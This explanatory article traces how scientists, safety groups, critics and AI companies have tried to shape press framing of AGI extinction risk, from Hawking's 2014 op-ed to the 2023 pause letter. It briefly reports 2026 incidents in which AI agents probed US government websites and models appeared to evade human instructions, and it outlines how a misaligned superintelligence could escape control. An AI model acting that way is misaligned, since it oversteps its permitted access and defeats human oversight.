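# How AI researchers and advocates have tried to shape press coverage of AGI risk

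## What framing is and who tries to frame AGI risk

Since about 2014, researchers, nonprofit groups and technology companies have competed to influence how the press presents the risk that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. They have written opinion articles and open letters, appeared on talk shows, published forecasts and a bestselling book, and bought advertisements and online videos. Some wanted to raise alarm, while others wanted to reduce it or turn attention to harms they thought more pressing.

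Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. The wider term "existential risk" also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose their prospects. Both risks are tied to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or humanity intend. The worry is that a system with some other aim, and more ability than the people trying to correct it, could treat those people as an obstacle. People who accept this reasoning disagree about the odds, with estimates from a few per cent to near certainty.

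### Frames

Most later work starts from Robert Entman's definition in *Framing* (1993). To frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning easier to notice, understand or remember. A frame can include a definition of a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy, though a given text may contain only some of these. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news. In this frame, a civil war abroad was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, their atheistic aggression was the moral wrong, and American support for the other side was the remedy.

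What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Seventy-two per cent chose the first programme. When the experimenters instead told other people that 400 would die under that programme, only 22 per cent chose it.

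That experiment changed the wording but kept the facts fixed, which rarely happens in politics. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, calls the result an equivalency effect and distinguishes it from an emphasis effect, which occurs when a speaker stresses one relevant consideration over another. For instance, people asked about a Ku Klux Klan rally may answer differently depending on whether they hear about free speech or public safety. Nearly all the fights over AI coverage are about emphasis. Emphasis frames raise different considerations, several of which can be sound, so a person who responds to them has not necessarily been tricked. Druckman reads the evidence as showing that citizens mostly use frames competently.

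Framing also differs from persuasion, at least in theory. Nelson, Oxley and Clawson argued in *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects* (1997) that older theories of persuasion deal with changes in belief, while a frame can work without changing any. Druckman's *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001) illustrates the difference with a town debating a new housing development. Persuading a resident would mean convincing them that the houses will help the local economy, while framing the issue would mean convincing them that the economy matters more here than the environment, whatever economic effect they expect.

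One event from late 2026 shows what framing looks like in AI news. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced in an essay that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reported this for the Associated Press under the headline *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Lotz (2026) covered it for the news site Axios under *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The German site FinanzNachrichten ran *Aufgrund von Sicherheitsbedenken verschiebt Anthropic den Start des Vortrainings* (2026) and added in the same headline that enthusiasm had returned to the stock market.

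All three headlines are accurate. The first presents a possibly unsafe model as the problem and the company's own caution as the remedy. The Axios headline adds a second remedy, rules for the industry. For the German site's investors, the delay itself is the bad news, and the site's summary warns that anyone hoping for faster progress from Anthropic may be a little disappointed. The writers could have based all three headlines on the same facts by choosing different ones to put at the top. Ortutay's article, for example, also reports Amodei's proposals for legislation and mentions the company's stock market debut eleven days earlier, which raised $81 billion.

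President Trump had already used a fourth frame, in which a pause is itself the threat. When OpenAI paused training that September after its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites, Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported both his remarks and the company's account, which presented the pause as the remedy.

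A reader who comes to see such a pause mainly as a matter of national rivalry has adopted a frame, while one who comes to believe that the paused model is dangerous has changed a belief. Campaigners usually want both, and it is seldom clear from press coverage alone which they achieved. A frame in an article may also have no effect on its readers. Entman stresses that people bring their own mental categories to a text and can miss even a heavily emphasised idea.

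### Hooks, messengers and media

An editor has to want a story before its frame can reach anyone. A hook is the detail that gets a story published or watched, such as a famous name, a number, a date or an event. The Open Notebook's *Why Now?* (2026), a guide for science writers, describes how a freelance writer sold an article about cottage cheese to *The Atlantic*. Cottage cheese was centuries old, but Greek yogurt sales were falling while demand for protein was rising. The sales figure made the story timely. Timeliness is also one of the eight news values in a journalism textbook, CUNY's *Chapter 4 News Value*.

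This is a problem for anyone warning about extinction, which has not happened and could not be covered if it did. For years, campaigners therefore had to create their own occasions for coverage, such as a letter signed by famous people or a survey figure that fitted in a headline. By 2026, incidents involving AI systems were creating some of these occasions. Condon notes that OpenAI's September pause was its second in three months, and that the first followed the disclosure of a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face. An incident is a stronger news hook than a letter, but campaigners cannot choose its date or details, and it may illustrate a different danger from the one they most fear.

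The messenger is the person or body that delivers a message. In an article on the limits of framing, Druckman addresses the worry that politicians and other elites can steer opinion at will, and proposes that people accept frames only from sources they find credible. On this account, a speaker is credible if the audience believes the speaker knows which considerations matter and trusts the speaker to disclose them honestly. To test the idea, Druckman gave students a statement about federal help for the poor that stressed either its cost to government or its benefit to people in need. Druckman attributed the statement to Colin Powell, the retired general, for some students and to Jerry Springer, the talk-show host, for others. In a pretest of seven sources, Powell had ranked highest on both knowledge and trust, and Springer lowest. Druckman concluded from this and a companion experiment that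 elites face "a clear and systematic constraint" in their use of frames. The usual messengers on AI fall between these two extremes, and many score well on knowledge and badly on trust, or the reverse.

Marketers sort the channels for a message by who controls them. Penn State Extension's *Owned, Paid, and Earned Media for Effective Marketing*, a guide for small businesses, describes the three usual categories. Owned media includes a group's own website or newsletter, paid media includes advertisements and sponsorship, and earned media is publicity through other people's outlets, such as a newspaper feature. Paying lets a group control the wording and timing. A group gives up that control with earned media, but audiences tend to find it more believable.

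The categories overlap in practice. An opinion article is earned media because an editor chose to print it, but its author wrote every word. Amodei's essay is both owned and earned. Weinberg, in *AI's 'Pacing' Obsession Misses Real Political Problem*, notes that Amodei habitually publishes the highest-stakes messages on a personal website. The site is owned media, where Amodei can make an argument of more than 4,000 words uninterrupted. News outlets then report on the essay, and that coverage is earned media, with headlines Amodei did not write.

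Much of this effort aims to shift the Overton window, the range of policies that can be proposed in public without seeming absurd. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank. The center describes politicians as followers more than leaders, who rarely champion a policy until much of society already regards it as legitimate. The window can move a long way. Federal law once banned the sale of alcohol in the United States, a policy virtually no politician would propose today. But the window usually moves slowly. The Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* gives the example of drunk driving, where tough penalties became law in all 50 states only after decades of advocacy.

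News coverage can keep the range of policies under debate from changing. Entman describes the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, in which leading politicians argued over whether to fight Iraq at once or try sanctions first. Almost none of them proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat it as newsworthy. Without publicity, the idea won few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to take it up. Advocates of a halt to AI development saw themselves as caught in much the same cycle.

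By autumn 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both calling for a slowdown, though Anthropic's Amodei still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". It is unclear how much campaigners contributed to this change. Nobody directly measures the Overton window, the range of ideas considered politically acceptable, and Ortutay ties the mounting pressure of those months to AI models that appeared to evade human instructions, which would have made news without any campaign.

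### The groups and what they want from coverage

The researchers trying to build AGI mostly work at a few companies, and they disagree about its risks. Some think their own field could kill everyone and want the press to treat that as a serious technical judgement. Others consider this science fiction and want journalists to cover AI's uses in medicine, science and productivity instead. These researchers worry that frightened legislators will write bad laws.

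Safety researchers study how advanced AI could go wrong and how to prevent it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, spent most of its history on alignment theory before it turned to public communication. MIRI wants governments to agree to halt the development of superintelligence, and it wants press coverage to state the reason without softening it. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, combines research with public advocacy. Its best-known effort aimed to make it possible for people such as ministers and professors to raise the risk of extinction from AI without embarrassment.

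The campaign groups put policy first. The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, is known for open letters, including a 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. ControlAI, based in Britain, lobbies legislators and tries to reach the public through online media. It wants coverage that voters will repeat to their representatives. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, holds street protests, which give the press images to use and show that people outside the industry object.

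Critics from AI ethics focus on harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of data labelers. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender are prominent among them. These critics want reporters to ask which company caused which harm to whom, and many of them argue that talk of extinction distracts from those questions.

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind need customers, investors, recruits and laws they can accept. Their messages differ and can change from week to week. Anthropic's is probably the most delicate, since it must present AI as dangerous enough to slow down and Anthropic as careful enough to keep building it. Amodei's essay defends building it on the grounds that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first and that safe development is possible, and adds that the company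 would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Critics see this message as advertising, and *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) calls existential risk the company's marketing department.

### What divides them

People who fear extinction from AGI disagree about whether to seek mass coverage. Supporters argue that governments act when voters care, and that the first account of an issue to reach the public may keep an advantage over later ones. But publicity about how powerful AI could become may attract more money and competitors, and a cause that becomes famous can become partisan. Those who give these dangers more weight prefer to brief officials and scientists privately.

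Advocates also disagree about how bluntly to describe the risk. Some tone the message down because they fear that people who first hear "everyone will die" will dismiss it as another doomsday prediction and stop listening. Their opponents reply that a moderate version misinforms. They argue that an official who has heard mainly about terrorists using AI to make bioweapons will write rules against misuse, and those rules may do little about a system that escapes its makers' control.

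Campaigns face the same difficulty in choosing which harm to name first. Job losses and faked videos are familiar, so a campaign that leads with them can find allies quickly. But the way a harm is framed tends to influence which remedy people ask for. Someone who thinks of AI chiefly as a threat to wages may ask for retraining or a tax rather than a treaty against superintelligence. Critics from AI ethics put injuries to living people before speculative ones as a matter of principle.

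Another question is who should speak about AGI risk. Company executives know what their unreleased systems can do, but they profit when people believe them. University scientists have less commercial interest but see less of the newest work, and protesters have little to gain but no special knowledge. People who agree on the substance can still disagree about who should speak. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf would take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power".

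## Famous scientists, film robots and Sophia, 2014 to 2018

In the film *Transcendence*, released in spring 2014, Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose mind lives on inside a computer. Four scientists used the film as the hook for an opinion article in the British newspaper *The Independent*. They were Stephen Hawking, the Cambridge physicist; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook; and the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014) warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history".

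They began with the benefits, which they thought could include an end to war, disease and poverty. Then they took the dangers in roughly chronological order: autonomous weapons, economic upheaval, and finally machines that improve their own design until they far surpass people. They argued that no physical law prevents anyone from arranging matter so that it computes better than a human brain. Such a machine might outsmart financial markets and manipulate political leaders, so the long-term impact of AI "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They compared humanity to people who hear that a superior alien civilisation will arrive in a few decades and reply that they will leave the lights on. Yet they asked only for more research, and complained that little of it went on outside a few nonprofit institutes. They named four, including Tegmark's own Future of Life Institute.

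*The Independent* named only Hawking in its headline, which it worded as a quotation from him. Russell, the only one of the four who worked on AI, appeared in the credits at the foot of the article. TechRadar's headline, *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*, also mentioned only Hawking, though its article named all four authors. The headline tied the danger to Apple's phone assistant, which Hawking and his colleagues had mentioned once, as an example of achievements that would look feeble beside what was coming.

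In December 2014, Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Elon Musk and Bill Gates issued warnings in the same period, and Scientific American traced all three to Max Tegmark's initiative. That account is probably too simple, because when Musk tweeted in August 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, he was recommending *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. But Tegmark was certainly good at bringing such people together.

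### A closed meeting and a mild letter

Tegmark's next project excluded journalists. From 2 to 5 January 2015 the institute gathered about 70 people at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept the media out and promised that nobody's remarks would be shared without permission, to make the discussion candid. They did not make the meeting public until it was over, according to *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The secrecy was useful because a company scientist who questioned the safety of the company's work might not do so again if a newspaper reported the remark.

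Most of the programme was sober, with long sessions on jobs, law, and how and when anyone might build human-level AI. Only one session, called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", dealt mainly with machines that rapidly make themselves smarter. Musk and Bostrom spoke at it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI sat on the panel. All three founders of DeepMind, the AI company that Google had bought a year earlier, attended the conference. In a passage quoted by the study guide SuperSummary, Tegmark later described the conference's aim as moving the conversation "from worrying to working".

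The Future of Life Institute's open letter of 11 January 2015, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, does not mention extinction or superintelligence. Its signatories came closest to alarm when they recommended research on how to reap the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They also wrote, uncontroversially, that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". A longer document attached to the letter, which listed research topics, did include a section on superintelligence.

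The wording was mild enough for people who agreed on little else to sign. Yudkowsky signed, as did Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who later became a leading sceptic of extinction risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also signed, and the list eventually passed 11,000 names.

The coverage was less mild than the letter. BBC News' headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, contradicted the signatories' request for more research. The article summarised the letter fairly well but then, under the subheading "Rampant AI", repeated Hawking's warning about the end of the human race from his December interview. Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, written for the technology site CNET, opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", while acknowledging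 that it was decades away. Gorey (2015), in *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal to keep AI from ending humanity*, included a picture of the Terminator, the killer robot from the films of that name, and said that the institute was promoting more regulation, although the letter contained no call for regulation. *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), from the news agency AFP, was calmer and listed weapons, liability for driverless cars and loss of control as matters that the signatories thought deserved study.

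Within days, Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused reporters of lying. The columnist pointed out that neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted anyone who helped write the institute's letter, and that journalists kept turning instead to Musk and Hawking, who were not AI researchers. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, told the magazine that one of its purposes had been to calm the press. He described an AI takeover as "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, was alarmed that reporters had focused almost entirely on superintelligence.

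Popular Science was right about the headlines, but it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. Soon after the column appeared, Musk pledged $10 million for safety research, to be distributed by the institute, and said in the announcement that civilisation might not recover from some of the possible outcomes. The magazine then conceded the point in an update. Reporters had misread the letter but understood what several of its best-known signatories believed. The two most famous had spent the previous months talking about doom, and famous names were the one good hook editors could find in a text bland enough for thousands of researchers to sign.

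### The trouble with Terminator pictures

Gorey's choice of picture was common, and safety researchers hated it. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* contains their fullest complaint. Its example is an article with a headline about Hawking warning of the rise of robots and a picture of an armed, evil-looking machine. The institute joked that such articles were rather impressive because they neatly summed up the scenario that AI researchers do not worry about.

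A picture like that suggests that the machine has become conscious, that it is malicious, and that it needs a metal body to be dangerous. The institute considered consciousness irrelevant, since a pedestrian hit by a driverless car is no better off if the car feels nothing. Its worry was that a machine would competently pursue the wrong goals, which can do harm without malice, just as people can flood an anthill by building a hydroelectric dam without hating ants. A superintelligent system would not need a metal body either, because with an internet connection it could make money, hack computers or pay people to do things for it.

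The Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) gives a more everyday example, in which someone must cut traffic congestion in San Francisco whatever the consequences. Closing every bridge from 5 to 10 in the morning would work, because far fewer cars could enter the city. The plan meets the stated goal but defeats its purpose, even though nobody intends any harm. An example like this is hard to illustrate with an interesting photograph, which was a large part of the problem.

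Other AI researchers disliked the pictures because they thought the fear itself was mistaken. When *Terminator: Dark Fate* came out in 2019, BBC News' *Why Terminator: Dark Fate is sending a shudder through AI labs* quoted Bengio as saying that superintelligent systems were very far off and that people should worry more about how humans abuse AI. (Bengio later became one of the most prominent scientists warning about extinction.) Edward Grefenstette of Facebook said of uncontrollable, all-powerful AI, "that's not going to happen". Both camps would therefore have welcomed an editor's decision to stop using Terminator pictures, even though they disagreed about the risk.

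Safety researchers first tried explanation, in pages like the institute's. Russell also tried a boycott. Danny Fortson, who interviewed him for *The Times*, reported that Russell refused interviews until the journalist agreed not to illustrate the article with a Terminator. Fortson found this a little ironic. In 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute had released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones hunt down student protesters and explode in their faces. Russell could fairly answer that the film was about autonomous weapons, where the actual danger is a machine with a body and a target. Still, the institute was willing to use frightening robots when they suited its message, just as Hawking and colleagues had used a Johnny Depp film.

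Others proposed different pictures. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher, told the BBC that journalists should show the cubicles of the people who develop AI. In 2021, researchers and campaigners started Better Images of AI, a free library of illustrations meant to replace pictures of androids and glowing brains.

Results were mixed. The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators* reported LeCun's remark that press pictures used to be "always Terminator, 100 percent" but that one now saw fewer of them. But *The Times* illustrated its review of Russell's book with a Terminator, and the BBC ended an article about the harm done by killer-robot pictures by asking readers whether they would have clicked on it without one. In 2022 the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence was still complaining, in *Sci-fi imagery linked to artificial intelligence tells the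 wrong story*, that an image search for the term brought up robots, humanoids and blue brains wired to circuits.

### The Luddite Award

The warnings also drew criticism from people who thought they would damage the economy. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours faster innovation, gives an annual Luddite Award for what it considers the year's worst anti-technology ideas. It published ten nominees for 2015 and invited the public to vote. "Alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" won with 27 per cent of the vote, ahead of nominees such as states that restrict automatic licence plate readers.

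ITIF (2016) argued that Musk and Hawking should stop talking about the distant future, more than that they were wrong about it. Its president, Robert Atkinson, accepted that neither man was a Luddite and that hardly anyone invested more in AI than Musk. He objected to the effect of phrases like Musk's "summoning the demon". He argued that doomsday scenarios frighten policymakers and the public, who will then support less research and adopt less of the technology, leading to fewer jobs and lower wages.

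ITIF had given its mock prize to a "loose coalition of scientists and luminaries". City A.M.'s *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk win 2015 Luddite Award* reduced the coalition to its two celebrities, so ITIF, which was criticizing the celebrity warnings, got publicity from the same famous names. The article also gave readers the correct version of the argument by quoting Hawking's point that the real risk from AI is competence, not malice.

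Russell and Tegmark (2015) had replied before the voting ended. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, they wrote that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had both worried about superhuman machines, and that "luddite" has lost its meaning if it covers Turing, Wiener, Gates and Musk. They denied wanting to slow AI research and argued that safety work would protect it, because a serious accident could destroy public confidence. BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?* reported that an editorial in the journal *Nature* also sided with those who were worried, defending their "legitimate concerns".

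Russell and Tegmark's best evidence was that AI had attracted more investment than ever in the two years since the debate heated up. This included a billion dollars promised to OpenAI, a new organisation whose backers included Musk. The growth counts heavily against Atkinson's prediction that frightening talk would deprive the field of funding, although investment might have grown even faster without such talk. It is also awkward for Russell and Tegmark, because critics would later claim that the early warnings had inspired the companies now racing to build AGI.

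### Sophia

While safety researchers were trying to get robots out of press pictures, Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong was putting a robot named Sophia on television. Sophia had a lifelike woman's face. The company's founder, David Hanson, had once built sculptures for Disney's theme parks. Jimmy Fallon showed the robot to a talk-show audience, as HackerNoon's *What do Sophia the robot and Miss Piggy have in common* recalled, and Hanson told one host that it was "basically alive". Sophia appeared on magazine covers, gave a speech at the United Nations and, according to the article *Sophia Robot*, sang Björk to more than 60,000 people at a Hong Kong music festival. In October 2017 Saudi Arabia made it a citizen.

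Reporters interviewed Sophia as they would a film star. In *An interview with the artificially intelligent robot Sophia*, Edwards (2017) brought up an already infamous video in which Hanson prodded the robot into agreeing to destroy humans. Sophia illustrated the myths that the Future of Life Institute was trying to dispel. It had a body, an apparent inner life and a stated wish to kill, but no goals that could hurt anybody.

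The Verge's *Sophia the robot's co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (2017) explained how Sophia worked. Software tracked faces and recognised emotions, and neural networks generated some of the robot's movements. But most of its conversation came from a simple decision tree, as in ordinary chatbots of the time, where the program answers Y when a person says X.

The co-creator in that headline was Ben Goertzel, then chief scientist at Hanson Robotics, who had done much to popularise the term AGI and by 2026 was a critic of safety campaigners. Goertzel agreed that Sophia was not AGI and called it "not ideal" that some people thought so, but saw benefits in the mistake. For most of Goertzel's career, the public had thought human-level AI was hopeless. Now, by Goertzel's guess, half of them thought it already existed, which Goertzel considered closer to the truth because he expected AGI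 within five to ten years. (In a poll at the Puerto Rico meeting, the median guess for human-level AI had been 2045.) Goertzel told The Verge that audiences could not follow an account of inference trees in a logic engine, but that seeing "a beautiful smiling robot face" gave them the feeling that AGI might be near. On funding, Goertzel added that the benefit of massive international publicity to a startup was "obvious".

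This is unusually frank for a communication strategy, and it may well describe audiences accurately. Its weakness is that the face would give people the same feeling with a 2017 decision tree behind it as with a real AGI, so they cannot tell from the feeling which one they have met.

On Twitter in January 2018, LeCun wrote that Sophia was to AI "as prestidigitation is to real magic", and suggested calling it "Potemkin AI" or "Wizard-of-Oz AI". He also blamed the media for covering it. In a later Facebook post, which The Daily Dot reprinted, he called the robot a puppet with "zero understanding of what it says" and wrote that many people were being deceived. *Facebook's head of AI really hates Sophia the robot* reported that exaggerations by Sophia's maker had long annoyed AI researchers.

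Goertzel's reply mixed a fair point with some abuse. Business Insider's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'* reported that he brought up the Russian propaganda on Facebook around the American election. He also argued that LeCun's systems at Facebook were just as narrow as Sophia's, so LeCun had no business calling one kind real AI and the other fake. Goertzel denied ever pretending that Sophia was close to human intelligence, but the article also quoted Hanson calling her "basically alive", which weakens the denial. Goertzel could be careful in interviews because Hanson and the robot were making the larger claim on stage.

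### The case for staying quiet

Before 2023 many safety researchers preferred private briefings to mass coverage, and episodes like these supported them.

Their main reason was that ideas lose accuracy as they spread. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity whose supporters included many people worried about AI, made the general argument in 2017 and called it the fidelity model. Mass media carry a short version of an idea to people who cannot ask questions, and the people who came up with the idea cannot correct what those readers and viewers then repeat. Long conversations and books reach fewer people but also convey the reasoning. The 2015 letter is a clear example of an idea losing accuracy, because it called for more research but within a day or so was being described as a pledge to rein research in.

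Bad coverage also did damage inside the field. The institute's page on myths describes two people who know each other's views only from press quotations and so think they disagree far more than they do. A sceptic who read about Bill Gates in a tabloid might wrongly think he believes superintelligence is imminent. Someone worried about AI who knew only the computer scientist Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars might wrongly conclude that Ng did not care about safety. This mattered because safety researchers hoped to recruit the same people who felt insulted by the headlines. A machine-learning professor who associated AI safety with red-eyed robots was unlikely to suggest it to a doctoral student.

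The safety groups also did not need public support for what they wanted at the time, which was money for research. The institute compared its request to home insurance, for which homeowners pay a modest premium without being convinced that their house will burn down, so long as the chance is not negligible. One rich donor could fund a research programme, and Musk did. A treaty or a halt to development would have needed public support, but few people were asking for either in 2015.

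When specialists kept quiet, the press went on covering AGI without them. Picture editors kept using Terminator images, and Hanson kept touring with Sophia. If Goertzel's guess was even roughly right, a great many people got their first idea of AGI from Sophia, which was a puppet. The institute itself never consistently followed the advice to keep quiet. It kept reporters out of its Puerto Rico meeting, then a week later published a letter whose signatories included two people the press was very likely to quote.

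The case for patience also depended on the forecast that superhuman AI was far off. The institute wrote that most people who had publicly worried about it guessed it was at least decades away. Researchers who expected to have thirty years could take the time to persuade universities and ministries through careful argument, but someone who came to expect AGI in five years would have much less reason to wait.

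## The press push of spring 2023 and the early-framing argument

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. The two products persuaded many safety researchers that superhuman AI was closer than they had thought. They also let reporters write about technology that readers could try for themselves. Fifteen days after GPT-4 appeared, the Future of Life Institute dropped the mild tone of its 2015 letter and asked the industry to stop.

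### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) mainly asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

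"Pause Giant AI Experiments" presented its reasons as a series of questions. Should people let machines fill the news with propaganda, automate even the fulfilling jobs, build "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity, or risk losing control of civilisation? The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. Somebody worried about any one of these things could sign, and the list eventually reached 31,810 names. But a halt to training bigger models suited some of these worries much better than others. It would do nothing, for example, about the propaganda that GPT-4 could already write.

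The Future of Life Institute released the letter on 29 March, and press coverage again led with the famous names. The web address of Fortune's article (2023) began with Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and called the pause a six-month "ban". The article itself was more careful and covered the proposals on liability, research funding and regulators. Business Insider described the request as a six-month moratorium on AI development, which was far broader than what the letter asked for. By 31 March the institute was explaining in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want a ban on all AI research or on products already in the market.

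Yoshua Bengio's signature was less famous but probably better evidence of a change among scientists. In 2019, he had still thought superintelligence was very far off. Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).

The letter's first footnote cited a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues on the harms of large language models. The four replied within days that the letter fed hype about powerful digital minds and neglected the people AI companies were already harming. No leading laboratory paused. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, that month.

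### The TIME essay

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. TIME published his response on the day the letter came out. He argued that nobody knows how to make an AI system care about people, and that a superhuman system that did not care would use their atoms for something else. Researchers usually learn from failed attempts, but he argued that this failure would kill them. He thought a solution could easily take thirty years, so a six-month pause would not be enough. If anyone built such a system under anything like present conditions, he wrote, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

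He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He said governments should shut down the big computer clusters, cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and track every specialised AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear exchange. He also told governments not to present this as a contest between nations. The essay included a message from his partner, whose daughter had lost her first tooth as GPT-4 was doing well on standardised tests. His partner felt it was all going too fast.

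Yudkowsky spent the next two days answering critics. Some accused him of calling for violence, and he replied that every law and treaty rests on force and that he had only been frank about the consequences. Others said he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that would not sign. He answered that he meant conventional strikes on datacenters, even when the country might threaten nuclear retaliation. This is the better reading of the text, but he needed several paragraphs to explain it, and the essay, written for a general magazine, had used "airstrike" and "nuclear exchange" only a few sentences apart.

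People who shared his worries disagreed about whether his essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, had helped. They debated it in a thread of the same title on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that had supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. One commenter expected the proposal to fail and to lose the field its credibility with people who wanted to use AI for good. Another thought that bombing Chinese datacenters was a suicidal policy for anyone who put the chance of doom below 20 per cent. A third said that extreme demands can win support for a movement's moderates.

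One participant tried the essay on four friends outside the movement. The first could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but took the experts' word that it was possible and favoured a drastic slowdown. The second also wanted safeguards, but found the essay overwrought and thought its argument skipped steps. The participant acknowledged that four friends are a very small sample, but their reactions suggest that a reader can accept the remedy without following the reasoning, which is roughly what Yudkowsky was counting on. He wrote that when outsiders first heard about extinction risk, they tended to say that perhaps nobody should build AGI, and that this had given him a flash of hope.

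### "Thank you for the drama"

The essay came up at a White House press briefing on 30 March. According to *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Peter Doocy of Fox News asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as "one thousand of the world's smartest people" wanted. Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had published the previous October, and said that a comprehensive process was under way. Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone would die and asked whether she agreed that it "does not sound good". When the room laughed, he said that the prediction sounded crazy but asked whether it was.

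Jean-Pierre mentioned the comprehensive process five times and closed with "Thank you for the drama." The exchange came right after a question about whether President Biden would throw out the first pitch of the baseball season. The next reporter, who asked about an American journalist detained in Russia, apologised for raising "a little more serious topic".

Doocy quoted Yudkowsky's prediction but left out most of its context. Yudkowsky had written that everyone would die if someone built a superhuman AI under present conditions. In Doocy's version, they would die unless AI development was paused indefinitely, and he did not explain why. He ended by asking whether Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, although Yudkowsky had written that the danger did not depend on consciousness. Jean-Pierre answered the question about extinction by repeatedly citing a blueprint on present harms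 involving discrimination, privacy and unsafe products, and nobody in the room objected.

Much of the coverage was about the laughter. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* treated the exchange as comedy about a "looming robot apocalypse". In *The Independent*, Asher's (2023) *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* put her laugh at the start of the headline and the prediction at the end. The most serious account came from Doocy's employer, Fox News. Its *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quoted Yudkowsky at length, described the administration as largely on the sidelines, and noted that the National Security Council had not commented after more than 24 hours. It also quoted senators from both parties who were taking an interest in AI. The chance to embarrass a Democratic White House may have made the story more attractive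 to Fox.

### Quantity or accuracy

Some safety advocates considered the briefing a triumph, even with the laughter. The next day, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum urged safety researchers to accept any interview on any outlet, and expanded the argument in a longer post in April. The contributor argued that the public knew almost nothing about the subject and that nobody would notice if a guest described an alignment technique wrongly. Most viewers would remember only that AI could kill everyone, which the contributor considered the important part. Even the biggest news stories last a median of seven days, so campaigners would have to keep supplying new ones. The contributor's model was Pete Buttigieg, a small-town mayor who became nationally known in the 2020 presidential race by appearing almost anywhere that would have him.

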